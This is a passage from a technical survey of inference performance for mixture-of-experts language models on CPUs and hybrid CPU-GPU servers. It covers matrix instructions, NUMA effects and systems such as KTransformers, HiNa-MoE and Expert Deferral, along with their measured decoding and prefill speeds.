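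AMD and Intel have agreed on a shared set of matrix instructions called ACE. HWCooling's *x86 ACE Instructions* links it to AMD's future Zen 7 cores, one generation after those in the EPYC 9006. ACE takes its inputs from AVX-512 registers and collects the results in a tile. xpu.pub's *Matrix Multiplication Comes to x86* (2026) predicts only modest speedups, because programs must move results out of the tile one row at a time. ACE's advantage is that it should add only about 3% to a core's area, while AMX takes up 12%. ACE also handles 4-bit numbers that share a scale factor, a common way of storing quantized weights.

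Arm's counterpart to AMX is the Scalable Matrix Extension (SME). Arm announced it in 2021, and Apple's M4 was the first chip to support it (Remke and Breuer, 2024, *Hello SME!*). An SME instruction takes a column of one matrix and a row of the other, multiplies every entry of the column by every entry of the row, and adds the resulting grid to a store of up to 4 KB. Repeating this for each matching column and row builds the full product.

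*Demystifying ARM SME to Optimize General Matrix Multiplications* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests SME on an Apple M4 Pro, where the cores in a cluster share one SME unit. One thread reached 4.0 trillion 8-bit operations per second and two reached 8.0 trillion, but adding more threads raised the total only to 8.4 trillion. The unit could load data at about 900 GB/s when the data took up less than 8 MB, but at only 145 GB/s above 16 MB. One expert of DeepSeek-V3 takes up 22 MB at INT4, so the lower rate applies to decode.

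xpu.pub considers sharing a matrix unit between cores better than giving each core its own, because several threads seldom need it at once. That is a weaker argument for a server that runs one large model, where every core multiplies matrices at the same time. In any case, Yang and colleagues note that few server CPUs have SME yet.

### Why a second processor can add little

Many servers have two or four processors on one board. Each processor has its own memory and reads the others' memory through a slower link between the chips. This is called non-uniform memory access (NUMA). Chen and colleagues measured the table's bandwidths for the Platinum 8452Y, and Yang and colleagues measured those for the other three Xeons. *ArcLight* (2026) reports the bandwidths for the Arm server.

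| Server | Own memory (GB/s) | Another processor's or node's memory (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Two Xeon Platinum 8452Y | 220 | 125 |
| Two Xeon Gold 6430 | 234 | 95 |
| Four Xeon Gold 6448H | 158 | 32 |
| Arm server with four memory nodes | 102 | 23–26 |
| Two Xeon Max 9462 with HBM | 425 | 89 |

If the software ignores NUMA, each processor in a two-processor server reads about half its data from the other processor's memory. If an 8452Y reads one half at 220 GB/s and then the other at 125 GB/s, it averages about 160 GB/s. The pair then reads about 320 GB/s, only 45% more than one processor using its own memory. The measured gain was smaller: when Chen and colleagues timed one layer of DeepSeek-V3 in Fiddler, an earlier hybrid inference program, a second processor cut the time from 6.9 to 5.8 milliseconds, or 16%.

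By default, the operating system puts each page of data (usually 4 KB) in the memory attached to whichever processor first writes to it, which may not be the processor that reads it later. The popular program llama.cpp can spread its threads evenly over the processors, but *ArcLight* points out that it doesn't tie the weights to the memory near those threads.

In *NUMA-Torch*, Weerakoon, Dewpura and colleagues (2026) tested several remedies on a server with two older Xeons. They timed prefill for 144 combinations of model, batch size and prompt length. Having the operating system place pages alternately in the two memories (interleaving) gave an average speedup of only 1.08 and slowed 44 of the 144 cases. Interleaving balances the load on the two memories, but half of the reads still cross the link. Using a single processor avoids the link but gives up half the cores and half the bandwidth,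 and it ran at 0.59 times the original speed.

One paper's method cuts each weight matrix in two, stores one half beside each processor, and runs the threads that use each half on the processor beside it. The processors then add their partial results once per block of the network. The method ran 1.38 times as fast as the original on average and was not slower in any case tested. The tests covered only prefill with small models, of at most 762 million parameters.

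The same method could also slow processing. A server with four processors handled 128-token prompts at about half the original speed, but 4,096-token prompts 1.56 times as fast. Coordinating the threads and adding up the partial results takes about as long for a short prompt as for a long one, so it takes up a larger share of the total time when a short prompt is split among four processors.

KTransformers splits every expert in an MoE model between the processors. Giving each processor half of the experts would keep the matrices whole, but if a token picks 8 experts at random from two equal halves, the busier processor gets 5.1 of them on average, so the layer takes over a quarter longer than with an even split. Chen and colleagues measured decoding up to 1.63 times as fast with KTransformers as with software that ignores NUMA.

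### Getting the same speed without rearranging the weights

KTransformers gets this speed by controlling the order in which the framework stores its weights and which memory holds them. HiNa-MoE, a software library that Yang and colleagues presented at the PACT conference in October 2026, changes neither. They tested it on the two Xeon Gold servers in the table above, one with two processors and one with four, and also ran its core routine on the HBM server.

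The first idea is to swap the roles of the two tiles, putting the weights in the tile that accepts ordinary order and the inputs in the one that needs regrouping. Before an expert runs, the framework already has to copy the values of the tokens routed to it into one small matrix, and HiNa-MoE regroups the numbers during that copy. For one token in DeepSeek-V3, this matrix has 7,168 numbers, while the first weight matrix it is multiplied by has 14.7 million. The results have a row for each output instead of each token, so the software transposes them as it stores them.

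HiNa-MoE uses AMX even for a single token, where KTransformers switches to AVX-512. If a step multiplies m tokens by n rows of BF16 weights, its arithmetic intensity is

$$\frac{mn}{m+n}\ \text{operations per byte}$$

The eight tile registers allow at most m = n = 32, which gives 16 operations per byte. With one token, the ratio is just under 1, so the aim is to read the weights as efficiently as possible. HiNa-MoE loads the weights with an instruction that keeps them from pushing other data out of the cache.

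The second idea makes interleaved pages work. A page of 4 KB holds 2,048 BF16 numbers, so a row of 6,144 weights fills three pages. With two processors, the pages of the first row belong to processors 0, 1 and 0, and those of the second row to 1, 0 and 1. The third row repeats the pattern of the first. In general, with N memory nodes and rows of K numbers, the pattern repeats every

$$T=\frac{2048N}{\gcd(K,\,2048N)}$$

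rows, where gcd is the greatest common divisor. T is small because designers nearly always make the dimensions of experts multiples of 128. It is 2 in this example and 16 for the shorter rows in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

Each processor works only on the pieces in its own memory, so almost no reads cross the link between the processors. It fills its tiles with rows that lie T apart and computes a partial sum for every output, and the software then adds these sums together. The operating system still places the pages by the alternating rule that did little on its own in the test by Weerakoon and colleagues, so the gain comes from matching the work to the pages. Adding HiNa-MoE to Intel's extension for PyTorch (IPEX) required changing about 30 lines.

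On the two-processor server, the expert routine reached up to 96% of the measured local bandwidth. Across all the tests, it averaged 1.73 times the speed of IPEX (maximum 3.37) and 1.68 times the speed of KTransformers (maximum 2.16). At 8-bit precision, it averaged 2.18 times the speed of KTransformers. The gains were larger on the four-processor server, which has slower links.

The time an expert took hardly changed between 1 and 16 tokens, as the roofline model predicts. A BF16 expert does one operation per byte for each token, and the two processors together can do nearly 290 operations in the time it takes to read a byte.

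Whole models gain less, because expert layers take up only about 80% of decoding time. Yang and colleagues ran three MoE models, one request at a time, on the two-processor server, which also has an Nvidia RTX A6000 GPU. On average, decoding was 1.99 times as fast as with the CPU version of vLLM (a widely used serving program), 1.70 times as fast as with IPEX and 1.22 times as fast as with KTransformers. The headline speedups of 3.37 for the expert routine and 2.09 for a whole model are both relative to IPEX, which does not account for NUMA. The best whole-model speedup over KTransformers, which does account for it, was 1.25.

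Another way to run an expert that doesn't fit in the GPU's memory is to copy it there each time it is needed. Yang and colleagues compared this with running the expert on the CPU for Mixtral-8x7B. The CPU was competitive at small and moderate batch sizes, but the GPU did better as the batch grew because each copy of an expert was then used for more tokens.

By a rough calculation, the two methods should break even at about 500 tokens per expert. The link to the GPU carries about 32 GB/s, and the CPU's expert work levelled off at about 16 trillion operations per second in the prefill tests. At one operation per byte per token, the CPU can process about 500 tokens in the time it takes just to copy the expert to the GPU. Mixtral uses 2 of its 8 experts for each token, so a batch would need about 2,000 requests to give each expert 500 tokens.

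In prefill, a single long prompt can supply that many tokens. Qwen2-57B-A14B uses 8 of 64 experts, so the same calculation gives a break-even prompt length of about 4,000 tokens. In the tests, letting the software send experts to the GPU raised prefill speed by 18% for prompts of about 2,000 tokens and by 53% for prompts of about 4,000. The GPU became useful at somewhat shorter prompts than estimated. Because HiNa-MoE keeps the weights in standard order, the software could copy them straight to the GPU.

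### CPUs with high-bandwidth memory

Each Intel Xeon Max 9462 processor has 64 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Yang and colleagues measured a memory bandwidth of 853 GB/s on a server with two of them, nearly twice what two Xeon Gold 6430s get from ordinary memory. HiNa-MoE's expert routine ran 3.41 times as fast as IPEX's on this server, a larger lead than on the ordinary servers, because reading the other processor's memory is almost five times slower than reading the local HBM. The test covered only single layers because 128 GB of HBM was too little to run the models from end to end.

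CPUs with HBM are a poor fit for large MoE models. Holding Kimi K3 at 4 bits would take 22 of them. One EPYC 9006 with ordinary memory is rated at almost twice the bandwidth measured on the HBM pair, and it can hold well over a terabyte. HBM on a CPU makes more sense for a model small enough to fit, but a dense model that filled all 128 GB would still reach fewer than 7 tokens per second.

Newer HBM systems are much faster. *Striking the Right Balance between Compute and Copy* reports memory bandwidth of up to 7 TB/s for Microsoft's Azure HBv5 cloud servers, whose AMD processors also use HBM. Hybrid inference is a cheaper way to combine HBM with ordinary server memory.

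## Mixture-of-experts models shared between a CPU and one GPU

In hybrid inference, the GPU runs the parts of a model that every token uses, and the CPU runs the parts that only some tokens use. With DeepSeek-V3, the GPU holds the attention layers, the router, the shared experts and the cached keys and values, while the routed experts stay in the server's main memory. At each layer, the GPU computes attention and the router picks eight experts for the token. The GPU sends the token's vector to the CPU, which runs those eight experts and returns the result. The GPU then adds this result to the output of the shared expert.

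This split makes good use of a small amount of fast memory. The parts on the GPU have about 17 billion parameters, only 2.5% of the total but nearly half of the 37 billion that the model uses for each token. At INT4 they take about 8.5 GB, which fits in a gaming card's memory.

### Sending the token to the weights

A simpler approach keeps the experts in main memory and copies the chosen ones to the GPU whenever a token needs them. The copies travel over PCIe, the standard link between a processor and its expansion cards. Version 4.0 carries about 32 GB/s each way. The routed experts that DeepSeek-V3 uses for each token take up 10.2 GB at INT4, so copying them would take a third of a second. That limits the speed to about 3 tokens per second no matter how fast the GPU is. The two Xeons that Chen and colleagues used can read the same data from their own memory at up to 440 GB/s.

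Sending the token to the CPU involves far less data. Its 7,168 numbers take up 14 KB, so sending them to the CPU and back in all 58 MoE layers moves 1.7 MB per token, which takes about 50 microseconds over PCIe.

*Fiddler* (Kamahori, Gu and colleagues, 2024) ran Mixtral-8x7B at 16 bits, which takes over 90 GB, on GPUs with 24 GB of memory by running the experts missing from the GPU on the CPU. Copying one expert to the GPU took about 50 milliseconds. A token uses two experts in each of 32 layers, so copying all of them would take over three seconds. Fiddler generated more than 3 tokens per second. On two test machines, it was on average 8.2 and 10.1 times as fast as an earlier program that copied experts to the GPU. It also used the spare GPU memory to hold the experts used most often in a sample of conversations, about a fifth of the total.

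*Efficient CPU-GPU Collaborative Inference for MoE-based LLMs on Memory-Limited Systems* (Huang, Lin and Lee, 2025) replaced this fixed selection with a cache of recently used experts. On a PC with a 24-core AMD processor and an RTX 4090, copying a Mixtral expert to the GPU took 28 milliseconds. Running it took 0.3 milliseconds on the GPU and 7.3 on the CPU, and running it on just two CPU cores was still faster than copying it. When an expert isn't on the GPU, the program runs it on the CPU immediately and copies it to the GPU in the background, in case the next tokens need it. The program reached 4.8 tokens per second, about 1.6 times Fiddler's speed. Most of that speed came from the CPU, since the cache made Mixtral only 15% to 35% faster than running every expert on the CPU.

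Zhong, Wang and Chen point out in *Apto* (2026) that keeping popular experts on the GPU helps less with newer models, because their routers often use all the experts about equally. How much expert work the GPU can take over then depends mostly on how many experts fit in its memory, and very few of DeepSeek-V3's experts fit on a single card.

### KTransformers

Chen and colleagues presented KTransformers at SOSP, an operating systems conference, in October 2025. They ran one request at a time on a server with two 36-core Xeon Platinum 8452Y processors, each with 1 TB of memory. The server used a 40 GB Nvidia A100 for 16-bit models and a 16 GB RTX 4080 for quantized ones. With earlier hybrid techniques, this kind of server processed prompts at 70 tokens per second and generated text at 4.7, and the GPU was busy less than 30% of the time.

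Most of the improvement in prefill came from the AMX routine described above. Using AMX instead of AVX-512 sped up prefill by up to 10.8 times. The routine reached 21.3 trillion operations per second, less than a third of the processor's theoretical peak of 73.7 trillion. Switching to AVX-512 for decode, where each expert usually has one token to process, made it up to 1.2 times as fast as using AMX throughout.

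Processing a prompt also creates uneven work, because some experts receive many more tokens than others. If each thread has a fixed share, some finish early and wait. KTransformers cuts the work into small pieces that threads take from a shared queue, which made prompt processing (prefill) up to 1.83 times as fast. Overall, it processed prompts 4.6 to 19.7 times as fast as Fiddler and llama.cpp.

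Much of the waste in decoding was on the GPU side. The CPU has to launch each small program that the GPU runs. Fiddler launched more than 7,000 programs per token at an average of 16 microseconds each, which took up 73% of the GPU's execution time. Llama.cpp launched about 3,000 per token at 5 microseconds each, or 21% of the time. Nvidia's software can record a series of these programs and launch them together, but in a hybrid system the recording normally breaks each time the GPU has to wait for the CPU. Chen and colleagues included the hand-offs to the CPU in the recording, so one recording covers the whole pass for a token. This made decoding up to 1.23 times as fast.

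KTransformers decoded 2.4 to 4.1 times as fast as Fiddler at 16 bits, without changing what the model computes. It was 1.25 to 1.76 times as fast as llama.cpp, the stronger competitor, at 16 bits and 1.77 to 1.93 times as fast with quantized models. It still ran DeepSeek-V3 at only 5.87 tokens per second at 16 bits.

### Expert Deferral

Part of the remaining problem is that the two processors take turns. In one layer of DeepSeek-V3 at 16 bits, the CPU was busy 74% of the time and the GPU 28%, but both were busy at once only 5% of the time. The next layer's attention needs the output of this layer's experts, so the GPU has to wait for the CPU to finish, and then the CPU waits for the GPU.

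Expert Deferral lets the GPU start before all the experts have finished. In each layer, the CPU first runs the experts that the router scored highest, and their output goes to the next layer as usual. The CPU runs the remaining experts while the GPU is already computing the next layer's attention, and their output arrives one layer late. If I_k is the input to the MoE block in layer k and S_k is the shared expert, the block's output becomes

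$$O_k = I_k + S_k(I_k) + R^{\text{imm}}_k(I_k) + R^{\text{def}}_{k-1}(I_{k-1})$$

where R^imm stands for the experts that run immediately and R^def for the deferred ones. The unmodified model would add the output of all eight of layer k's own experts. The change does little damage because each layer of a transformer adds its result to a running total, so a late contribution still reaches the layers above. The last layer defers nothing, so every expert's output counts in the end.

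Deferring two of the eight experts cut the time per layer by 19%, and deferring three cut it by 26%. Deferring a fourth didn't help because the CPU was already busy all the time. With three deferred, the whole model decoded 33% faster, and the GPU was busy 37% of the time, up from 28%. The largest gain for any model was 45%. KTransformers doesn't defer experts during prefill. The tokens of a long prompt together use almost every expert, so running immediate and deferred experts separately would make the CPU read nearly all of them twice.

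Chen and colleagues tested the INT4 version of DeepSeek-V3 on LiveBench, which covers coding, mathematics, reasoning and other skills. Deferring six experts lowered the average score by 0.5%, compared with 13.3% when they left out six experts entirely. Deferring six lowered the mathematics and reasoning scores by 1.6% each. The average loss grew to 1.9% with seven experts deferred and 6.7% with all eight. On four other benchmarks and three models, scores changed by no more than two points in either direction.

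The later KTransformers documentation is more cautious than the paper, recommending that users defer one to four experts per token because deferring five to seven "may introduce noticeable accuracy loss". It covers many more models than the three in the paper, so the 0.5% figure may not apply to all of them.

### Streaming the weights to the GPU for long prompts

Wang and colleagues identified four ways in which local systems fell short of cloud services. Users had to accept quantized or otherwise altered models. Prompts longer than about 12,000 tokens took more than 30 seconds to produce a first token. Decoding ran below 20 tokens per second. Speed fell sharply when several requests ran at once. Their system, presented at the OSDI conference in July 2026, has two AMD EPYC 9355 processors, with a combined theoretical memory bandwidth of 1,228 GB/s, and one or two RTX 5090 cards.

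For long prompts, they went back to copying weights over PCIe, because each copied expert then processes hundreds or thousands of tokens. One thread copies the weights of the next layers to the GPU, a second runs the layers, and a third frees each expert's memory as soon as that expert has finished. The threads run at the same time, so the GPU can compute with one expert while the next is being copied. The experts share a reusable buffer of about 11 GB, enough for one layer, because allocating and freeing memory separately for some 44,500 weight matrices would take too long.

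Streaming the weights to the GPU takes almost the same time for any prompt length. At 8 bits, the routed experts take up 654 GB, and PCIe 5.0 carries at most 64 GB/s, so a single pass takes at least 10 seconds. For a 1,000-token prompt, this is slower than using the CPU, which can process the prompt in a few seconds. For a 32,000-token prompt, 10 seconds is a third of the 30-second limit. Wang and colleagues use the CPU for prompts of up to 4,000 tokens and stream the weights for longer ones.

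With one GPU, Wang and colleagues' system read long prompts at up to 1,200 tokens per second, processing 32,000 tokens within 30 seconds. This was more than ten times as fast as using their own CPUs, and 2.8 times as fast as they estimated KTransformers would be with AMX on prompts of that length. A second GPU raised the speed to 1,800 tokens per second. The two cards have to exchange data over PCIe, and would normally send a token's numbers once for every expert it uses on the other card. Wang and colleagues instead give both cards a copy of every token and have each return one partial sum per token, which halves the traffic.

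Other systems have adopted the same division of work. KTransformers can now run long prompts layer by layer on the GPU, above a threshold that its documentation suggests setting at roughly 1,000 to 4,000 tokens. *A 35B Hybrid-Attention Mixture-of-Experts Model on a 6GB 2011 GPU* (2026) describes a version for a very old card with a slower PCIe 2.0 link, in which the GPU handles the prompt and the CPU does all the decoding.

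### Decoding speeds and the bandwidth ceiling

Wang and colleagues reached their 28 tokens per second with mostly 4-bit weights, and 21.5 with the original 8-bit weights, partly by making the CPU's threads wait for each other less often. Each expert's two expanding multiplications have to finish before its shrinking one can start. Their software makes only the threads working on that expert wait.

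Their paper gives two speeds for KTransformers at INT4. The first, 16 tokens per second, is a published figure for the two Xeons, which have 440 GB/s of memory bandwidth. The second, 22 tokens per second, is what Wang and colleagues measured on their own EPYC server. The introduction attributes the 22 to a "rerouted" model, apparently meaning Expert Deferral. On the same hardware, the comparison is therefore 28 against 22, a gain of about a quarter. Most of the gap between 16 and 28 comes from the EPYC server's memory bandwidth, which is 2.8 times that of the Xeons.

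The next table compares these speeds with the limit set by memory bandwidth. It counts only the routed experts, which the CPU has to read for each token.

| Software and server | Weights | GB read per token | Ceiling (tokens/s) | Measured (tokens/s) | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTransformers, two Xeons | 16-bit | 41 | 11 | 5.9 | 55% |
| KTransformers with Expert Deferral, two Xeons | 16-bit | 41 | 11 | 7.8 | 72% |
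| KTransformers, two Xeons | INT4 | 10 | 43 | 16 | 37% |
| KTransformers, two EPYCs | Mostly 4-bit | 12 | 100 | 22 | 22% |
| Wang and colleagues, two EPYCs | Mostly 4-bit | 12 | 100 | 28 | 28% |
| Wang and colleagues, two EPYCs | 8-bit | 20 | 60 | 21.5 | 36% |

The systems get closest to the ceiling when they have the most weights to read from CPU memory. Each token also involves work that doesn't shrink with those weights, such as attention on the GPU and hand-offs between the processors. This work takes a larger share of the time when the expert weights are smaller or the memory is faster.

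In each layer of the 8-bit model, attention takes about 350 microseconds on the GPU, then the experts take about 450 on the CPU. Over 61 layers, this comes to roughly 50 milliseconds per token. The CPU reads about 780 GB/s while running the experts, or 64% of the theoretical bandwidth, so a large part of the shortfall is time when it isn't reading from memory. Even with infinitely fast memory, the time spent on attention would limit the system to about 47 tokens per second.

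Wang and colleagues expect decoding speed on cheaper CPUs to scale roughly in proportion to memory bandwidth, but their timings suggest a weaker effect. Halving the bandwidth would raise the time per layer from 800 to 1,250 microseconds, leaving 64% of the speed instead of 50%. Doubling it would make decoding about 40% faster.

KTransformers also used more of the Xeons' memory bandwidth than the 221 GB/s estimated in the section on memory bandwidth. That estimate combines the speed at INT4 with the CPU's 74% busy time, which Chen and colleagues measured at 16 bits. Using the 16-bit speed instead gives about 324 GB/s while the CPU is busy, almost three-quarters of the server's nominal bandwidth.

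### Several requests at once

On the EPYC server, adding a second request to KTransformers reduced each user's speed by 40%, because the CPU had to read almost twice as many experts. Wang and colleagues reduced this slowdown by using the time when one processor would otherwise be idle. While the GPU computes attention for one request, the CPU runs experts for the other, and then the processors swap requests.

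With perfect overlap, the two requests would take 900 microseconds per layer, the time the CPU needs for its share of the work, instead of the 1,600 it takes to run them one after the other. That would raise total output by 78%. The measured gain was 56%, for a total of 33.6 tokens per second, or 16.8 per request. Adding more requests brought little further gain. Six together produced only 61% more than one, which left each user with fewer than 6 tokens per second.

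A long new prompt can also delay answers already in progress. KTransformers alternates between decoding and prefill, processing the prompt in 256-token pieces. Wang and colleagues found that this raised its time per token to as much as 2.45 times normal. Their own system assigns prefill to one of two GPUs and decoding to the other, with one shared copy of the weights in main memory, and its time per token rose to at most 1.54 times normal.

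Adding GPUs helps most when there are many simultaneous requests. LMSYS's *Accelerating Hybrid Inference in SGLang with KTransformers CPU Kernels* (2025) reports tests of KTransformers inside SGLang, a program for serving models on many GPUs, using DeepSeek-V3 at INT4 on a server with two Xeon Gold 6454S processors and up to eight Nvidia L20 cards. Going from one card to eight sped up a single request by only 26%, but raised total output for eight simultaneous requests by 264%, to nearly 20 tokens per second per request. More cards can hold more experts, so the CPU reads less.

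In another test, the eight-GPU server answered 1,000 chat requests, up to 40 at a time. It generated 88 tokens per second in total. The median gap between tokens was 0.3 seconds, or about 3 tokens per second for each user, far below the 20 that Wang and colleagues take as the standard.

### Ordinary PCs

The case for running experts on the CPU is weaker on a desktop computer. Zhong and colleagues used a PC with an RTX 5080 and an Intel Core Ultra 9. Its CPU could process expert weights at 51.7 GiB/s, and PCIe 5.0 could copy them to the GPU at 51.4 GiB/s. Main memory could deliver 98 GiB/s, nearly enough to supply both at full speed, so it makes sense to use both at once. On the Xeon server, which has 440 GB/s of memory bandwidth and a 32 GB/s link to the GPU, copying could add little.

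KTransformers leaves each expert where it is. In a test on this PC, running Qwen3-30B-A3B with four requests at a time, the GPU was idle for 93.7% of the time that KTransformers spent on experts. Apto, which Zhong and colleagues built, puts the experts that a layer needs in a queue. The GPU takes experts from one end, starting with those already in its memory, and the CPU takes them from the other. If only one expert is left, both run it and Apto keeps whichever result arrives first. On an otherwise idle PC, Apto decoded 1.3 times as fast as KTransformers on average across three models. The comparison excluded Expert Deferral, and the CPU was limited to the older AVX2 instructions.

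The gap was larger when other programs were using the CPU. While software was compiling in the background, Apto was on average 3.2 times as fast as KTransformers. Such interruptions are common when a coding agent runs tools on the same machine as its model. In one recording of agents at work, the tools' CPU use jumped from 2% to 96% within 0.9 seconds. In *CCAMoE* (2026), cutting KTransformers from 16 CPU threads to 4 raised its time per token from 49.7 to 90.4 milliseconds with the same Qwen model on a machine with an RTX 4090.

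When several requests run together, the choice of experts to copy to the GPU also matters, because copying one saves time only if it has enough tokens to process. The method in *Efficient CPU-GPU collaborative MoE inference via Adaptive Expert Assignment* (Lv, Liao and colleagues, 2026) therefore copies the experts with the most tokens and leaves the others on the CPU. The table shows the paper's timings for one layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, with 64 of the layer's 256 experts already on the GPU. The layer is done only when both processors have finished.

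| Experts copied to the GPU | CPU time (ms) | GPU time, including copying (ms) | Time for the layer (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.28 | 0.46 | 3.28 |
| 2 | 2.87 | 1.89 | 2.87 |
| 4 | 2.52 | 2.66 | 2.66 |
| 8 | 2.31 | 3.56 | 3.56 |
| 12 | 2.21 | 4.22 | 4.22 |

Copying four experts saves about a fifth of the time, but copying eight is slower than copying none. The full system also predicts the busy experts one layer ahead and starts copying them early. It decoded up to 39.5% faster than the best competing program.

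### What the GPU still contributes

For a single user with a short prompt, the GPU speeds up decoding less than its hardware would suggest. On the EPYC server, the GPU takes about 21 milliseconds per token to run its part of the model, which has 17 billion parameters. The CPU reads the experts at 780 GB/s, and at that speed it could read the GPU's part at 8 bits in about the same time. This rough estimate leaves out the attention cache and the arithmetic, so the CPU would actually take longer. The GPU saves more time on the slower Xeons, where it takes roughly 50 milliseconds per token and the CPU would need about 100 just to read the GPU's share of the weights at 16 bits.

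The GPU matters more as the text gets longer because it keeps the growing attention cache out of main memory. Wang and colleagues' 4-bit system slowed from 28 to 19 tokens per second as the context grew to 128,000 tokens, even with the cache on the GPU.

The GPU helps most during prefill, where a consumer card cut waits from several minutes to less than 30 seconds. Prompts of 32,000 tokens are common when a model works through documents or code, and a CPU without matrix instructions takes too long to process one.

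A hybrid server is still slower than a system that runs the whole model on accelerators. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports that 16 Nvidia GB300 GPUs run Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, at 118 tokens per second for each user, or 370 with speculative decoding. The standard of 20 tokens per second is a minimum for comfortable reading, and agents that write long chains of reasoning before they answer need much more.

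## Large models with no GPU at all

Without a GPU, the CPU also has to run attention, keep the growing attention cache in main memory and process the whole prompt. Most published CPU-only speeds come from hobbyists or chip makers, and the machines, models and precisions vary so much that few can be compared.

### Sparse and dense models on the same server

The closest thing to a controlled test is LMSYS's *Cost Effective Deployment of DeepSeek R1 with Intel® Xeon® 6 CPU* (2025). Engineers at Intel ran several models on a server with two 128-core Xeon 6980P processors, using their own CPU version of SGLang. Each model handled one request at a time, with a 1,024-token prompt and a 1,024-token answer. DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, which has 22 billion active parameters, are MoE models. The dense model is a 70-billion-parameter Llama that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1.

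The table shows the results with 8-bit weights. Its last column gives the speed of llama.cpp on one of the two processors, because llama.cpp ran even slower when spread across both.

| Model | Kind | GB of weights read per token | Wait for first token (s) | Tokens/s | Tokens/s with llama.cpp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion parameters | MoE | 37 | 1.9 | 14.7 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | MoE | 22 | 1.2 | 19.3 | 4.7 |
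| Llama 70B, trained to imitate R1 | Dense | 70 | 2.6 | 13.1 | 5.1 |

DeepSeek-R1 has more than nine times as many parameters as the Llama model but ran slightly faster. Qwen3-235B almost reached the 20 tokens per second that cloud users expect. A large sparse model is therefore usable on a CPU server for one user with a short prompt.

The sparse models gained less speed than the reduction in data read per token suggests. The dense model reads 1.9 times as many bytes per token as R1 but took only 13% longer. According to LMSYS, the routine that runs the experts reads memory at 1.45 TB/s, or 85% of the server's rated bandwidth. At that rate, reading R1's 37 GB would take about 26 of the 68 milliseconds R1 takes per token. Some of the remaining time goes to Python code that launches each step, and some to reading the same attention cache more than once. Doubling the memory bandwidth would save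 about 13 milliseconds per token and bring R1 to roughly 18 tokens per second.

Attention is hard to speed up during decoding because each new token supplies only one row of numbers to multiply. In many models, though, several queries share one set of keys and values (eight do in Qwen3-30B-A3B), so Yang and colleagues' software gathers those queries into a small matrix and multiplies it using AMX. This helped Qwen3-30B-A3B more than Mixtral, because attention makes up a larger part of Qwen's decoding work.

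Poor software can waste most of a server's speed. ServeTheHome's *Running the Deepseek-R1 671B Model at FP16 Fidelity Alongside Virtualized Workloads* describes tests on two 192-core AMD EPYC processors. Some configurations, including one that didn't account for which memory was attached to which processor, ran at only about 0.1 tokens per second. After some tuning, ServeTheHome reached about 1.9. It also stored the weights in 16 bits, which doubles the data read from memory without improving on R1's original 8-bit weights. Intel's engineers ran those original weights at 12.9 tokens per second, and on two benchmarks the model was as accurate as on a GPU.

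SGLang's *cpu server* guide recommends a flagship server with two processors for dense models above 20 billion parameters. MoE models with fewer than 10 billion active parameters can run on more common Xeons, fourth generation or later.

### Old and ordinary machines

In *Capacity over TFLOPS*, Yune, Majeed and Balan (2026) tested whether clinics could run a large model on computers they already own. They used Gemma 2 27B, a dense model from Google, as a stand-in for a medical model of the same size. At 4 bits, its file is 16.65 GB, too large for the 6 GB and 4 GB graphics cards in their two machines. A six-core AMD desktop generated 2.36 tokens per second after an 18-second wait for the first token. A 2018 mobile workstation generated 0.62 tokens per second after an 85-second wait.

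The desktop was reading about 39 GB/s, close to what a typical desktop's memory can deliver. The mobile workstation read only about 10 GB/s, so something other than bandwidth probably limited its speed. It was also eight times slower than the desktop on a model with only 2 billion parameters.

Findley (2026), in *Running Gemma 4 26B at 5 tokens/sec on a 13-year-old Xeon*, ran an MoE model of almost the same total size on a storage server that cost less than $300 and had two Xeon processors from 2013. The server generated about 5.2 tokens per second, more than twice the speed of the desktop.

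This result is expected if sparsity helps, but the two tests differ in much more than sparsity. Gemma 4 26B has about 4 billion active parameters, and Findley stored each in 8 bits, so generating a token required reading roughly 4 GB from memory, compared with nearly 17 GB for the dense model. The server had two processors, each with its own memory, while the desktop had one. The models are two generations apart, and neither test measured answer quality.

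The software also differed. Findley's Xeons are too old for AVX2, the vector instructions that the program's fast routines need. Without those routines, the program at first skipped the expert calculations, about 240 per token, and used whatever numbers happened to be in memory. The output was fluent gibberish in several languages until Anthropic's Claude found the fault and wrote a patch. Even with the patch, the server read only about 21 GB/s, half the desktop's rate, so its old processors probably reduced the benefit it got from sparsity.

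*Does Mixture-of-Experts Actually Help Inference on Consumer and Edge Hardware?* (2026) uses a fairer design, although its tests ran on accelerators. It compares one MoE model with three dense ones, using the same software version, 4-bit format and twelve prompts. The dense models cover both the MoE model's active parameter count and its memory footprint. A similar test of Gemma 4 26B would compare it with dense models of about 4 billion and 26 billion parameters. Nobody appears to have published such a test on a CPU.

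Larger models also run on old servers. Tyler August's *No GPU, No Problem* (2026) describes a video in which a hobbyist ran GLM 5.3 Flash, Qwen 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 27B on a 14-year-old Dell server with 348 GB of memory. The top speed was about four tokens per second, but August doesn't say which model reached it. The hobbyist estimated that a similar server would cost about $600 second-hand.

### Models designed for CPUs

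The models above were made with GPUs in mind. Poperszky instead designed a family of models together with a program for running them on CPUs, called CFLOW. In the main design, the dense part of each layer uses results from one layer earlier, and the output of the experts arrives two layers late. This resembles Expert Deferral, but the model is trained with the delay from the start. The delay gives the program time to fetch one layer's weights while it computes another. CFLOW also stores weights in small blocks, in the order the processor will use them. These blocks led to up to 7.3 times fewer misses in the processor's fastest cache, but sped up the multiplications by only 1.12 to 1.36 times.

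The largest model has 30.9 billion parameters and uses two of eight experts in each layer. It also has a large dense part, so about 20 billion parameters are active. On a 16-core Intel cloud server, it decoded at 5.94 tokens per second. Qwen2.5-32B, a dense model of similar total size, reached 4.75 with llama.cpp and 1.65 with vLLM on the same type of server.

Poperszky points out that the comparison does not control for quality. The CFLOW designs are proofs of concept trained on TinyStories, a collection of synthetic children's stories, whereas Qwen2.5 is a general-purpose model. The lead over llama.cpp seems to come from the model rather than CFLOW. The sparse model needed to read 10.2 GB per token, so CFLOW read about 61 GB/s. The dense model needs to read at least 16 GB per token at 4 bits, so llama.cpp must have read at least 76 GB/s.

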